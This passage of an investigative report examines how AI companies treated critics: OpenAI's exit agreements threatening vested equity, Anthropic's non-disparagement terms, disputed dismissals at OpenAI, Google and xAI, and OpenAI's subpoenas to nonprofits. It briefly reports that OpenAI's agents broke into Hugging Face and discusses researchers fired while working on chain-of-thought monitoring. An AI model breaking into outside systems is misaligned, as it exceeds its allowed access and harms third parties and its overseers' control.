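The General Release offers little support for the first two allegations, because it expressly let former staff file complaints with government agencies and give them information. Other contracts may support those allegations better, since the whistleblowers also complained about OpenAI's employment agreements. The General Release gives more support to the fourth allegation, because it required people to give up any money they might recover from a claim an agency pursued on their behalf or receive for taking part in an investigation. OpenAI could argue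 that this did not cover an SEC award, which the government pays, but an employee without a lawyer might not have seen the difference.

A more recent case suggests that the SEC takes such waivers seriously. In May 2026, it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker under the same rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). Foot Locker's separation agreements let former staff take part in investigations but barred them from receiving whistleblower money. OpenAI's release was similar, though Foot Locker's clause mentioned SEC investigations more directly.

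A lawyer for the OpenAI whistleblowers said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. No penalty appears to have followed. The SEC can close an inquiry without announcing it, so its silence doesn't show that it considered the agreements lawful.

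Members of Congress also pressed the company. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office passed the whistleblowers' letter to reporters, said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on people's right to speak up, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for its revised contracts and how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. OpenAI had by then pointed to an anonymous reporting line, introduced in March 2024, and to a staff handbook that prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked which would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract, a question that matters because a company can usually rewrite its handbook whenever it likes.

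### What other companies asked for

In the summer of 2024, a commenter on LessWrong alleged that Anthropic had also asked staff to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity.

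McCandlish at first described some of the agreements as "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. A former employee who left in 2022 replied that his had explicitly forbidden him to reveal it. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement, and that everyone who had signed one was now free to say so. Anthropic would continue to honour mutual agreements, as OpenAI did. The former employee, whom Anthropic had meanwhile released from his agreement, said he didn't think the company had behaved that badly.

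Anthropic's conduct was milder than OpenAI's in the most important respect. Someone dismissed or laid off who turned down severance to stay free to criticise Anthropic would lose money they had not yet earned, perhaps a few weeks' or months' salary. But the agreements kept the public from knowing who had promised to stay silent, and Anthropic disclosed its practice only after someone else had raised it, several weeks after OpenAI's became a scandal.

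Much less is public about the exit terms that AI companies used in 2025 and 2026. Companies rarely publish these contracts, and a secrecy clause would stop former staff from doing so. One departure shows how ordinary vesting can look like a penalty. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in its headline that he "gave up his equity" to leave. Coxon had been there for four months, and he said staff had to stay for six before any shares vested. Under that rule, he would have lost the shares whatever his reason for leaving. He also said he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

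### Were the terms ordinary?

The best defence of OpenAI is that employers commonly ask departing staff not to disparage them. One start-up founder wrote in the Anthropic discussion that both severance templates they had received, one from an investor and one from a law firm, contained non-disparagement and secrecy clauses. Companies have understandable reasons for wanting these clauses. A dismissed employee may give the public a distorted account, which the company often can't answer without exposing private information about other people. Secrecy about the terms also stops the next person from demanding the same payment.

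Critics of OpenAI's contract often point out that it put earned pay at risk, had no end date and was secret. The last two features made the contract more harmful, but they were not very unusual. Anthropic had used secret clauses, and the non-disparagement clause that the founder posted from the law firm's template had no end date either.

OpenAI's exit agreements differed from ordinary severance agreements because they threatened vested equity, which employees regard much like salary they have already been paid. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back such equity was "egregious and unusual". A company that offers severance gives employees new money in exchange for their silence, whereas OpenAI offered only to let them keep what they already had.

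The grant agreements had always required a release of claims, so OpenAI could reasonably argue on legal grounds that the units were never unconditional. That doesn't excuse the non-disparagement clause. A new employee who read about the release would expect to promise not to sue, but would have no reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism. The secrecy clause made the surprise more likely, since people who had left could not warn those still earning their units.

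### Threat and penalty

It is established (the highest of the four grades) that OpenAI let departing staff keep pay they had already earned only if they promised not to criticise the company. The condition is in OpenAI's own contract, and its representatives repeated the threat to equity in emails. There is no evidence that OpenAI ever carried out the threat.

OpenAI's exit agreements penalised criticism even though the company sent the same papers to critics and non-critics. Its representative was probably telling the truth when they wrote that the rule applied to everyone. Equal treatment normally suggests that criticism was not the reason for an action, but here the contract itself singled out criticism. Under the non-disparagement clause, former employees risked everything they had earned at OpenAI if they publicly attacked the company, but nothing if they praised it. The clause covered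 both safety researchers and people with grudges about pay, so it matters little which group the lawyers who wrote it had in mind.

The reversal is weaker evidence. OpenAI acted quickly once the terms were public, which may mean its leaders could not defend them, or that they were as embarrassed as Altman said. Either way, the contract's wording shows what the company demanded, but not whether anyone at OpenAI would really have taken a critic's shares. Barnes thought suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would have been totally against the company's interests, and she may be right.

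But a threat can do harm even if the company never means to carry it out. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* makes this point about former employees who may have kept quiet because of the clause. Kokotajlo seems to have lost nothing, but he did not know that when he had to decide whether to sign. Most of his colleagues faced the same choice and signed.

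## Have AI companies dismissed staff who raised concerns or published criticism?

AI companies have dismissed several people who had criticised them or raised concerns internally. No court or agency has found that the criticism was the reason in any of the five disputes below. Two of the disputes arose at OpenAI, where hundreds of other employees have signed a public call for slower AI development without any known penalty.

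| Employee | Dismissal | Concern | Employer's position | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satrajit Chatterjee | Google, March 2022 | Google's claims about chip design by AI | Asked the court to throw out his lawsuit | Ambiguous |
| Protesters against Project Nimbus | Google, after protests in 2024 | AI and cloud services for Israel's military | Asked the court to throw out their lawsuit | Ordinary conduct, tentatively |
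| Devin Kim | xAI, September 2025 | Safety of the chatbot Grok | No comment when he sued | Ambiguous |
| Ryan Beiermeister | OpenAI, January 2026 | Sexual content in ChatGPT | Discrimination against a colleague, which she denies | Ambiguous |
| Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang | OpenAI, October 2026 | Loss of the ability to monitor AI models | Mishandling of sensitive information; all three deny leaking any | Ambiguous |

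### The three OpenAI researchers

Balesni, Korbak and Wang worked on monitoring OpenAI's models. This work relies heavily on a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that AI companies should keep these notes readable. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI and three of its competitors.

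By the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. In August, Balesni and some colleagues proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He said he discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. Separately, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. METR was going to investigate, and Korbak complained internally that it would not get enough access.

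The researchers also criticised the company and the industry in public. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reprints posts in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI was investigating the leak. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, and asked to see the three researchers' chats with him on Signal, a private messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. OpenAI fired the three on 1 October, less than two months after Balesni's proposal.

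By their own accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason:

- Korbak told the Journal, whose report Hindustan Times reprinted, that he had "interacted with a third party through unsanctioned channels".
- Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express. He took this as an accusation of leaking.
- Wang said the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, had opened one sensitive message by mistake, and had reported it immediately.

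OpenAI's best argument is that it was investigating a real leak of valuable information. The investigators also questioned other employees, so they do not seem to have started with a list of three critics. Some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear, so the company could not check what they had told him. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. That may be true, but an employer could still reasonably object to staff using them with someone it suspects of a leak.

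OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of criticism. It had authorised Balesni to speak to Greenblatt about his proposal and put Korbak on the team working with METR. A simple dislike of critics is therefore a less likely motive, although managers may have become less tolerant after METR's report on Hugging Face alarmed the public.

OpenAI's explanation is weakest in Wang's case. Wang said the only reason she had heard was the email access, but a spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI did not have a problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something she did with the email, but it has not said so publicly. Its research leaders wrote, in the note that Financial Express reproduced, that the company is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If that is right, either Wang's account is incomplete or OpenAI did not believe she had made a good-faith mistake.

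In the same note, OpenAI referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published, but did not describe it. The breach may be a serious offence that the company has legal reasons to keep private, or it may be an empty claim too vague for anyone to disprove.

Korbak's case shows how hard it can be to separate misconduct from criticism. His job was to talk to METR, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help examine the records of the attack, so OpenAI must have objected to the channel Korbak used or to what he said. If he revealed a trade secret, the company had an ordinary reason to dismiss him, but if he told METR about a safety problem that managers wanted to keep quiet, firing him for it would be retaliation, even if he also broke a rule about messaging apps.

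The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with outside auditors. Instead, it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. The agreements are some evidence that OpenAI had not fired the researchers to get rid of METR, but weak evidence, because by then the company was under heavy political pressure to accept outside scrutiny.

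Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that on 29 October twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, though such a letter can't compel a reply.

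The case is ambiguous, but the unexplained gap in Wang's case brings it closer to probable retaliation than the others. Evidence that OpenAI knew that staff who had not criticized it also used Signal with outsiders, and took no action against them, would probably justify a higher grade.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, led the team that wrote the rules for how people may use the company's products. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow adult content, according to TechSpot. Beiermeister told colleagues that she opposed the plan. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence.

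The stated reason for Beiermeister's dismissal was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called this "absolutely false". OpenAI denied that her departure was related to concerns she had raised there, according to Futurism. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, relying partly on anonymous sources, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* notes.

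Beiermeister's case is also ambiguous. OpenAI accused the three researchers of misconduct in the course of their safety work, but its stated reason for dismissing Beiermeister has no connection with her objection. The public can't tell whether the accusation against her is true, and even a false accusation would not prove retaliation, because OpenAI's managers may have believed it. The timing is weak evidence too. Arguing about what ChatGPT should allow was part of her job, so she had probably objected to other plans before and kept her position.

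Some former employees see a pattern at OpenAI. One of them, Girish Sastry, wrote after the October dismissals that the company "throws around vague explanations" and expects people to forget. Thezvi makes a similar point about the firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who claims that OpenAI used the alleged leak as a pretext to fire him for taking security concerns to the board.

Several disputes of this kind are a reason to start with a higher estimate of the chance that OpenAI retaliates, but together they are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI hired many outspoken safety researchers, so it would eventually have dismissed some of them even if it never punished criticism. The disputed cases also get far more press coverage than the critics who stayed.

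### The lawsuits against Google and xAI

Chatterjee was a senior engineering manager at Google, and part of his job was to evaluate a project that used AI to design the physical layout of computer chips. Google had published a paper promoting the method, and he challenged it. Google fired him in March 2022, and he sued that May.

In the *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), Chatterjee's lawyers at Ortiz Law Office call Google's statements about the project fraudulent and describe him as a whistleblower. "Verified" means that Chatterjee swore under penalty of perjury that the complaint was true, not that anyone else has checked his account.

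Google asked the court to throw out the case, but Judge Frederick Chung tentatively refused in July 2023, as The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023) reported. He held that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google fired him for refusing to take part in something illegal. Chatterjee had not yet had to prove the alleged facts, because at that stage a judge decides only whether they would amount to retaliation if true.

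Knowing whether Google's chip method works wouldn't show why the company fired Chatterjee. Google could have fired him for questioning the method even if it works as claimed, or for an unrelated reason even if it doesn't. The Star counted him as at least the third researcher to leave Google after clashing with it over AI, but that count doesn't show why any of them left.

Devin Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as an early engineer in 2024 and rose quickly to a leadership role. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court, alleging that he had repeatedly warned that Grok could encourage discrimination and help people build weapons of mass destruction. In one episode, Grok likened itself to Hitler, and Kim says he then worked to reassess its political bias.

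Kim says his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, resisted safety measures and once told him that "AI will kill us all anyway". Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reported that Kim also accuses Ba of misrepresenting figures to avoid an audit that European law required. Kim had scheduled a safety presentation to company leaders for mid-September 2025. He says Ba called him into his office shortly before it and fired him.

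Kim's account would be fairly strong evidence of retaliation if he could prove it. The timing is close, and he says the person who made the decision was openly hostile. But xAI and SpaceX had not commented when Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) appeared, so the public had only his side. A supervisor might also dismiss someone before an important presentation because he had already decided to replace them. Kim filed the suit days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity could do the most damage. The timing of the suit may have been tactical, but that doesn't make his claims less likely to be true.

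Unusually, Kim does not accuse the head of the company. He says Musk wanted proper safety testing, and that Ba ignored his instructions to do it until Musk intervened in one case. If so, any retaliation could have come from a manager who was acting against xAI's own policy. Staff who criticize their company may therefore be at risk from their immediate boss even if the chief executive supports them.

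The Google protesters objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI services to Israel. In a lawsuit, they claim that Google fired them for protesting its business with Israel and what they considered discrimination against Palestinian, Arab and Muslim workers. In September 2025, Judge Beth Labson Freeman let their federal retaliation claim continue because it needed "more fact development", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers’ Retaliation Claim* (2025). She dismissed some of their state-law claims.

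HR Dive, citing court documents, reported that the protesters entered Google's premises and that security staff confronted them before their arrest. Most employers would punish staff for an office protest that ended in arrests, whatever its cause, so ordinary discipline is a more likely explanation than retaliation for the dismissal of those who took part. That assessment would have to change if Google had tolerated equally disruptive protests about other subjects, or if it also dismissed people who only expressed support.

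### Critics who kept their jobs

In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's subpoenas to nonprofits. Although his team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone, he began by writing that he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI did not fire Joshua Achiam. About four months later, it disbanded his team, moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made him "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) reported that OpenAI described this as a routine reorganisation. In July 2026, Achiam announced that he was leaving after nine years. He said there was no special reason, that he had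 been thinking about it for a long time and that the moment felt right, according to the Chinese-language news report *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌* (莊).

Reading this as retaliation through slow demotion is unconvincing because OpenAI often breaks up its safety teams and its safety leaders often leave. It formed a team to work on controlling superhuman AI in July 2023 and dissolved it less than a year later. The head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams all left around the same time as Achiam, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The case is therefore best graded as ordinary conduct. Achiam had also shown that he was willing to make his complaints public, although people who leave a company on good terms sometimes keep theirs to themselves.

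In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to slow the development of advanced AI. Wang, who signed it, counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all employees at the leading companies. The three researchers claim that nearly 400 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

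If that figure is right, signing the petition was not dangerous in itself. Even if all three researchers had signed and OpenAI had fired them for it, more than 99% of the OpenAI employees who signed would have kept their jobs. OpenAI may still have retaliated against the three, because a company that wanted to discourage dissent could hardly fire 400 people at once and would probably pick out a few prominent ones.

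The petition is also a fairly easy test of a company's tolerance of criticism, because the signatories were criticising the pace of the whole industry, and by September Altman had endorsed slowing down. Achiam's case is more informative because he criticised something his own employer was doing, alone and under his own name. Shane Jones did the same at Microsoft, where AIWI lists him as still employed.

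Other employees raise concerns privately, and their companies may ignore them. The House Democrats, citing The New York Times, said two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished the two employees. Being ignored harms an employee much less than being fired, though it may be just as bad for safety.

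### Why these disputes rarely resolve

A manager can have more than one reason for dismissing someone, and may not know which mattered most. An employee who argues with executives for months may become tiring to work with, and a manager may then dismiss them for a minor breach that would normally be forgiven. Both can be sincere when the manager cites the breach and the employee says it would not have mattered without the criticism. Personnel files might settle the question, but they are private.

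Companies also have good reasons not to explain why they fired someone. A detailed account could expose a colleague who complained, reveal the secret the company was trying to protect, or lead to a defamation suit. But a company that fired someone on a pretext would give the same reasons for its silence. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private, and thezvi, who distrusts the company, accepts that it may have legitimate reasons to do so.

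A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its emails, but the process is slow. Sixteen months passed between Google firing Chatterjee and the court letting his case proceed, and the court based that decision only on his allegations. By September 2025, more than a year after the Nimbus protests, the protesters' lawsuit was no further along, and a separate charge before the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces American labour law, was still open.

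A court could reject Chatterjee's or Kim's claim without deciding whether the company punished a critic. Both rely on California laws that protect people who report lawbreaking or refuse to take part in it, so either claim could fail because the conduct they objected to was legal. Chatterjee's lawyers therefore present a scientific disagreement as fraud, and Kim's argue that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would break the law.

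Many disputes never reach a public ruling. Employment contracts often require arbitration, a private hearing before someone other than a judge, and OpenAI's former exit agreements did too. A company can also settle by paying the employee to drop the case and keep the terms secret. The employee may need the money and want to avoid years in court. But the evidence then stays private, and other employees can't tell whether the company paid because it had retaliated or because a settlement was cheaper than a trial.

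## What did OpenAI demand from nonprofits in 2025, and what did it cost them?

In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The company wanted to know whether Musk was behind the criticism. It also asked several of the groups to name all their donors and hand over everything they had about how OpenAI was run.

### Musk v. Altman

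Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024 he sued the company and Sam Altman, claiming that they had abandoned its charitable mission in order to make money. By the end of that year the suit had come to center on his request that the court block OpenAI's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025, but in October it formed a for-profit company in which the nonprofit owns 26%.

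In February 2025, Musk made an unsolicited $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI. The company countersued in April, claiming he was trying to harm it through lawsuits, press statements, social media posts and "a sham bid". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in August that Musk had to face these counterclaims, as The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025) reported. The counterclaims gave OpenAI a reason to look for evidence that he was paying or directing its other critics. OpenAI's lawyers also said Musk had discussed financing the bid with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, according to *OpenAI lawyers question Meta’s role in Elon Musk’s $97B takeover bid*. That is probably why the subpoenas mention Meta.

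Musk's complaint contained 26 claims, but only two went to trial (Fortune, 2026). He argued that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust created by his donations and had unjustly enriched itself, and sought $134 billion (Local News Matters). On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge immediately accepted the verdict. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

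### The seven recipients

Field (2025) identified the seven groups in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a report for The Verge. The groups included a one-person watchdog and a large charitable foundation.

| Recipient | When OpenAI served it | What it had done about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Early August 2025; also its general counsel, Nathan Calvin | Filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's claims; campaigned for SB 53, a California AI safety bill; joined public letters about the restructuring |
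| The Midas Project | 19 August; also its founder, Tyler Johnston | Helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page critical report; organised an open letter that drew more than 10,000 signatures |
| Future of Life Institute | 2 October; its president, Max Tegmark, in August | Criticised the restructuring |
| San Francisco Foundation | By October | Led a petition asking California's attorney general to block the restructuring |
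| Ekō, a consumer watchdog | By October | Campaigned to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | By October | Joined a public letter against the restructuring |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | By October | Opposed the move to a for-profit structure |

Encode filed an amicus brief in the lawsuit, but Ekō, LASST and The Midas Project did not, according to Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI. Page is not neutral, because he had worked with several of the recipients on a letter opposing the restructuring.

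At least two groups say they had told OpenAI about their funding or any links to Musk before it subpoenaed them. The San Francisco Foundation met the company's representatives months earlier and said it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise, according to its chief impact officer, Judith Bell. Emma Ruby-Sachs, who runs Ekō, told NBC News that her group had written to OpenAI that small donations from individuals made up more than 70% of its funding, and that it had run several campaigns against Musk. For one of them, it put up a billboard in Times Square showing him in a crown. OpenAI did not have to take either group's word, but it could have asked them to confirm what they had already told it.

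OpenAI had a more specific suspicion about CANI. The group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the owners, an elderly couple, said they had named the company after the street's old name.

NBC News disclosed that its reporter's fellowship had received money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups that received OpenAI's demands. That is a reason for some caution about NBC's report, but the most important evidence does not depend on it, because OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the text of the requests to Encode and the subpoena to Johnston.

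### How OpenAI delivered the subpoenas

Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin. Calvin says he was surprised when a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

Kwon replied that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard vendor. He said OpenAI had been told that someone called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time, so the visit should not have surprised Calvin. Only Calvin had firsthand knowledge of that evening, but both men could be sincere, because Calvin may have missed a call or not understood what it was about.

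Johnston was travelling when his roommate messaged him that a man was at their door in Oklahoma with legal documents. OpenAI had hired a local firm, Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston eventually received the documents by email. They were two 15-page subpoenas, one for him and one for The Midas Project.

### The nine requests to Encode

Thezvi reprints all nine. "Musk" in the table also covers his companies and anyone acting for him, such as Jared Birchall, the head of his family office.

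| Request | Documents that OpenAI wanted | Limited to Musk or Meta? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any role Musk had in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Any role that Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute had in Encode's lobbying, statements or other work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Not entirely |
| 3 | Encode's communications with any of them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Not entirely |
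| 4 | Any actual or possible donation, loan or investment from Musk | Yes |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to either | No |
| 7 | Everything about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Any role Musk had in the open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | Musk's bid, or any other bid for all or part of OpenAI | Partly |

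The first and fourth requests would have been fairly easy to answer. Calvin says Musk doesn't fund Encode and has never spoken to anyone there, so its lawyer could have made some checks and replied that no such documents existed.

The second and third requests look similar to the first, but they cover more because they name the Future of Life Institute. Encode and the institute are both nonprofits concerned with AI risks, so they could easily have exchanged messages about OpenAI without Musk's involvement. The third request would have required Encode to produce those messages too.

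The fifth request asked Encode to identify everyone who had given it any money, and no longer mentioned Musk. Complying would have taken little work, because OpenAI asked only for documents "sufficient to show" the funders, and a list might have been enough. But Encode would have had to name donors who had no connection with Musk and may have expected privacy.

The sixth request would probably have required the longest search. Encode had campaigned over OpenAI's structure, so "all Documents and Communications" on the subject could include Encode's drafts, strategy and messages to allies and officials. OpenAI already had records of its own governance, so it could mainly learn from Encode what other people were saying and planning.

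Calvin objected most to the seventh request. SB 53 set transparency rules for large AI developers, and California's legislature was still considering it when OpenAI served him. The request covered "all Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, including" any about Musk's involvement. Because Musk's involvement was only one example, the request would also have covered a text from Calvin to a legislator about the bill's wording, even if neither had mentioned Musk.

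OpenAI's lawyers limited the eighth request to Musk's involvement with the open letter, rather than asking for everything Encode had about the letter. They could have limited the seventh request in the same way.

The ninth request covered Musk's bid and any other attempt to buy OpenAI or its assets. Encode was unlikely to have much material on this beyond its own comments on the news.

The list that Kwon published probably comes from the subpoena to Calvin, because it refers to "You or ENCODE" as separate parties. According to Calvin, the subpoena sent to Encode's corporate address asked about its funders and any communications with Musk. He said OpenAI might have been able to defend that subpoena as an honest inquiry, but he thought it went too far in demanding that he personally turn over texts and emails with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. His subpoena did not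 require him to testify.

### How the other demands differed

OpenAI asked all four groups that Page knew about (Encode, LASST, Ekō and The Midas Project) for a full list of their funders and everything they had on OpenAI's governance. Its lawyers' other requests varied by group.

OpenAI asked Johnston for documents on any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit company, whether or not Musk was involved. It did not ask him about SB 53, as Kwon pointed out when he published the subpoena. Johnston said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him. But he said that answering the rest would in practice have revealed to the company whom he had talked to about the restructuring, including reporters, congressional staff, allied groups and former OpenAI employees.

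LASST reportedly received requests about two other California bills: SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have barred OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company. The lawyers evidently did not ask every group about the same bills, so someone must have chosen the bills for each group.

OpenAI asked the San Francisco Foundation a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, then requested anything connected with OpenAI's structure or governance. Bell told Field that OpenAI wanted to know what the foundation was "doing strategically" about the restructuring. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described the institute's subpoena as "quite broad".

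### The costs

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston found a lawyer who helped him understand that he did not have to produce everything. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the recipients would face large bills whether they searched their records or asked a court to cancel the subpoenas.

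The same legal bill would hurt some groups far more than others. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so legal fees of $20,000 would have used up more than a quarter of that. Johnston was also its only employee, so any time he spent on the subpoenas took him away from his campaign. He complained that the paperwork arrived in the critical weeks before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to approve the restructuring.

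*The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees and others close to the company, and Johnston's messages about the open letter contained private information about people who had signed it. If he had complied in full, OpenAI would have learned who was talking to him. Some of those people might still have been bound to confidentiality, even after the company released former staff from their non-disparagement clauses.

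The demand could deter sources even if Johnston never handed over a name. Former employees who read about the subpoenas learn that OpenAI may ask a court for their messages and that a one-person nonprofit would have to pay to fight the request. Nobody can count how many people decided not to contact Johnston for that reason.

Johnston says every insurer he approached for legal insurance afterwards turned him down. He says at least one told him it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field.

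This could be the most lasting harm, because a watchdog without insurance may have to be more careful about what it publishes. But the only evidence is Johnston's own account. If an insurer did cite the dispute as a reason, then the dispute contributed to at least one refusal. The other insurers' reasons are less clear. Johnston applied only after the subpoenas, so there is no earlier application for comparison, and a tiny organization that publishes accusations against rich companies might have struggled to get insurance anyway.

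Calvin called the episode "the most stressful period of my professional life". He waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to tell the full story because he didn't want to distract from the bill. Bell thought the subpoenas distracted people from the restructuring, since reporters were writing about legal papers instead of who would control the charity's assets.

The subpoenas don't seem to have stopped the two groups that have described their experience in the most detail. SB 53 became law, and Calvin later criticised OpenAI in a widely shared post. Johnston kept campaigning, although he said he might not have if he had been a bit less experienced or more easily intimidated. The publicity may even have helped them by bringing their complaints about the restructuring to a new audience. But these people chose to speak out, and a group that quietly dropped a campaign after hearing about the subpoenas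 would be much harder to find.

### What OpenAI received

OpenAI appears to have got very little from Encode. Kwon wrote that Encode's lawyers said it had no documents matching some requests and refused to respond to others, and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. He also described the exchanges between the two sides' lawyers as civil and professional. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection. Both accounts could be true, because the lawyers could have talked without OpenAI answering the objection.

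Under federal court rules, a nonparty that objects in writing by the deadline can generally withhold its documents unless a judge orders it to produce them. OpenAI therefore had to either seek such an order or drop its requests.

OpenAI subpoenaed Meta in June 2025, Meta objected in July, and in August OpenAI asked the court to order Meta to comply. Meta called the request "overly burdensome" (Fortune, 2025), although it could afford to comply far more easily than Encode or The Midas Project. On 29 August a magistrate judge, who handles such disputes for the main judge, temporarily blocked further demands about Musk's bid and Meta's role in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

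That ruling probably gave OpenAI less reason to press Encode about Meta or the bid. It doesn't explain why OpenAI left the objection about SB 53 unanswered, since the bill was a separate subject. The lawyers may have decided that the documents weren't worth a fight, or that a judge would refuse. But they were still pursuing nonprofits more than a month after the ruling, when they served the Future of Life Institute.

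Field wrote in October that Johnston had so far avoided handing over "the full extent of the documents requested", so he may have handed over some. In the same report, Bell and Aguirre criticised the breadth of their subpoenas but did not say what, if anything, their organizations had given OpenAI.

By mid-October, Kwon had written that "discovery is now closed, and that's that". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence, so its close left little time to argue over a subpoena served on 2 October. In the posts that thezvi reprints, Kwon still says OpenAI is curious about who was working with Encode, but he cites no document linking Musk to any of the nonprofits.

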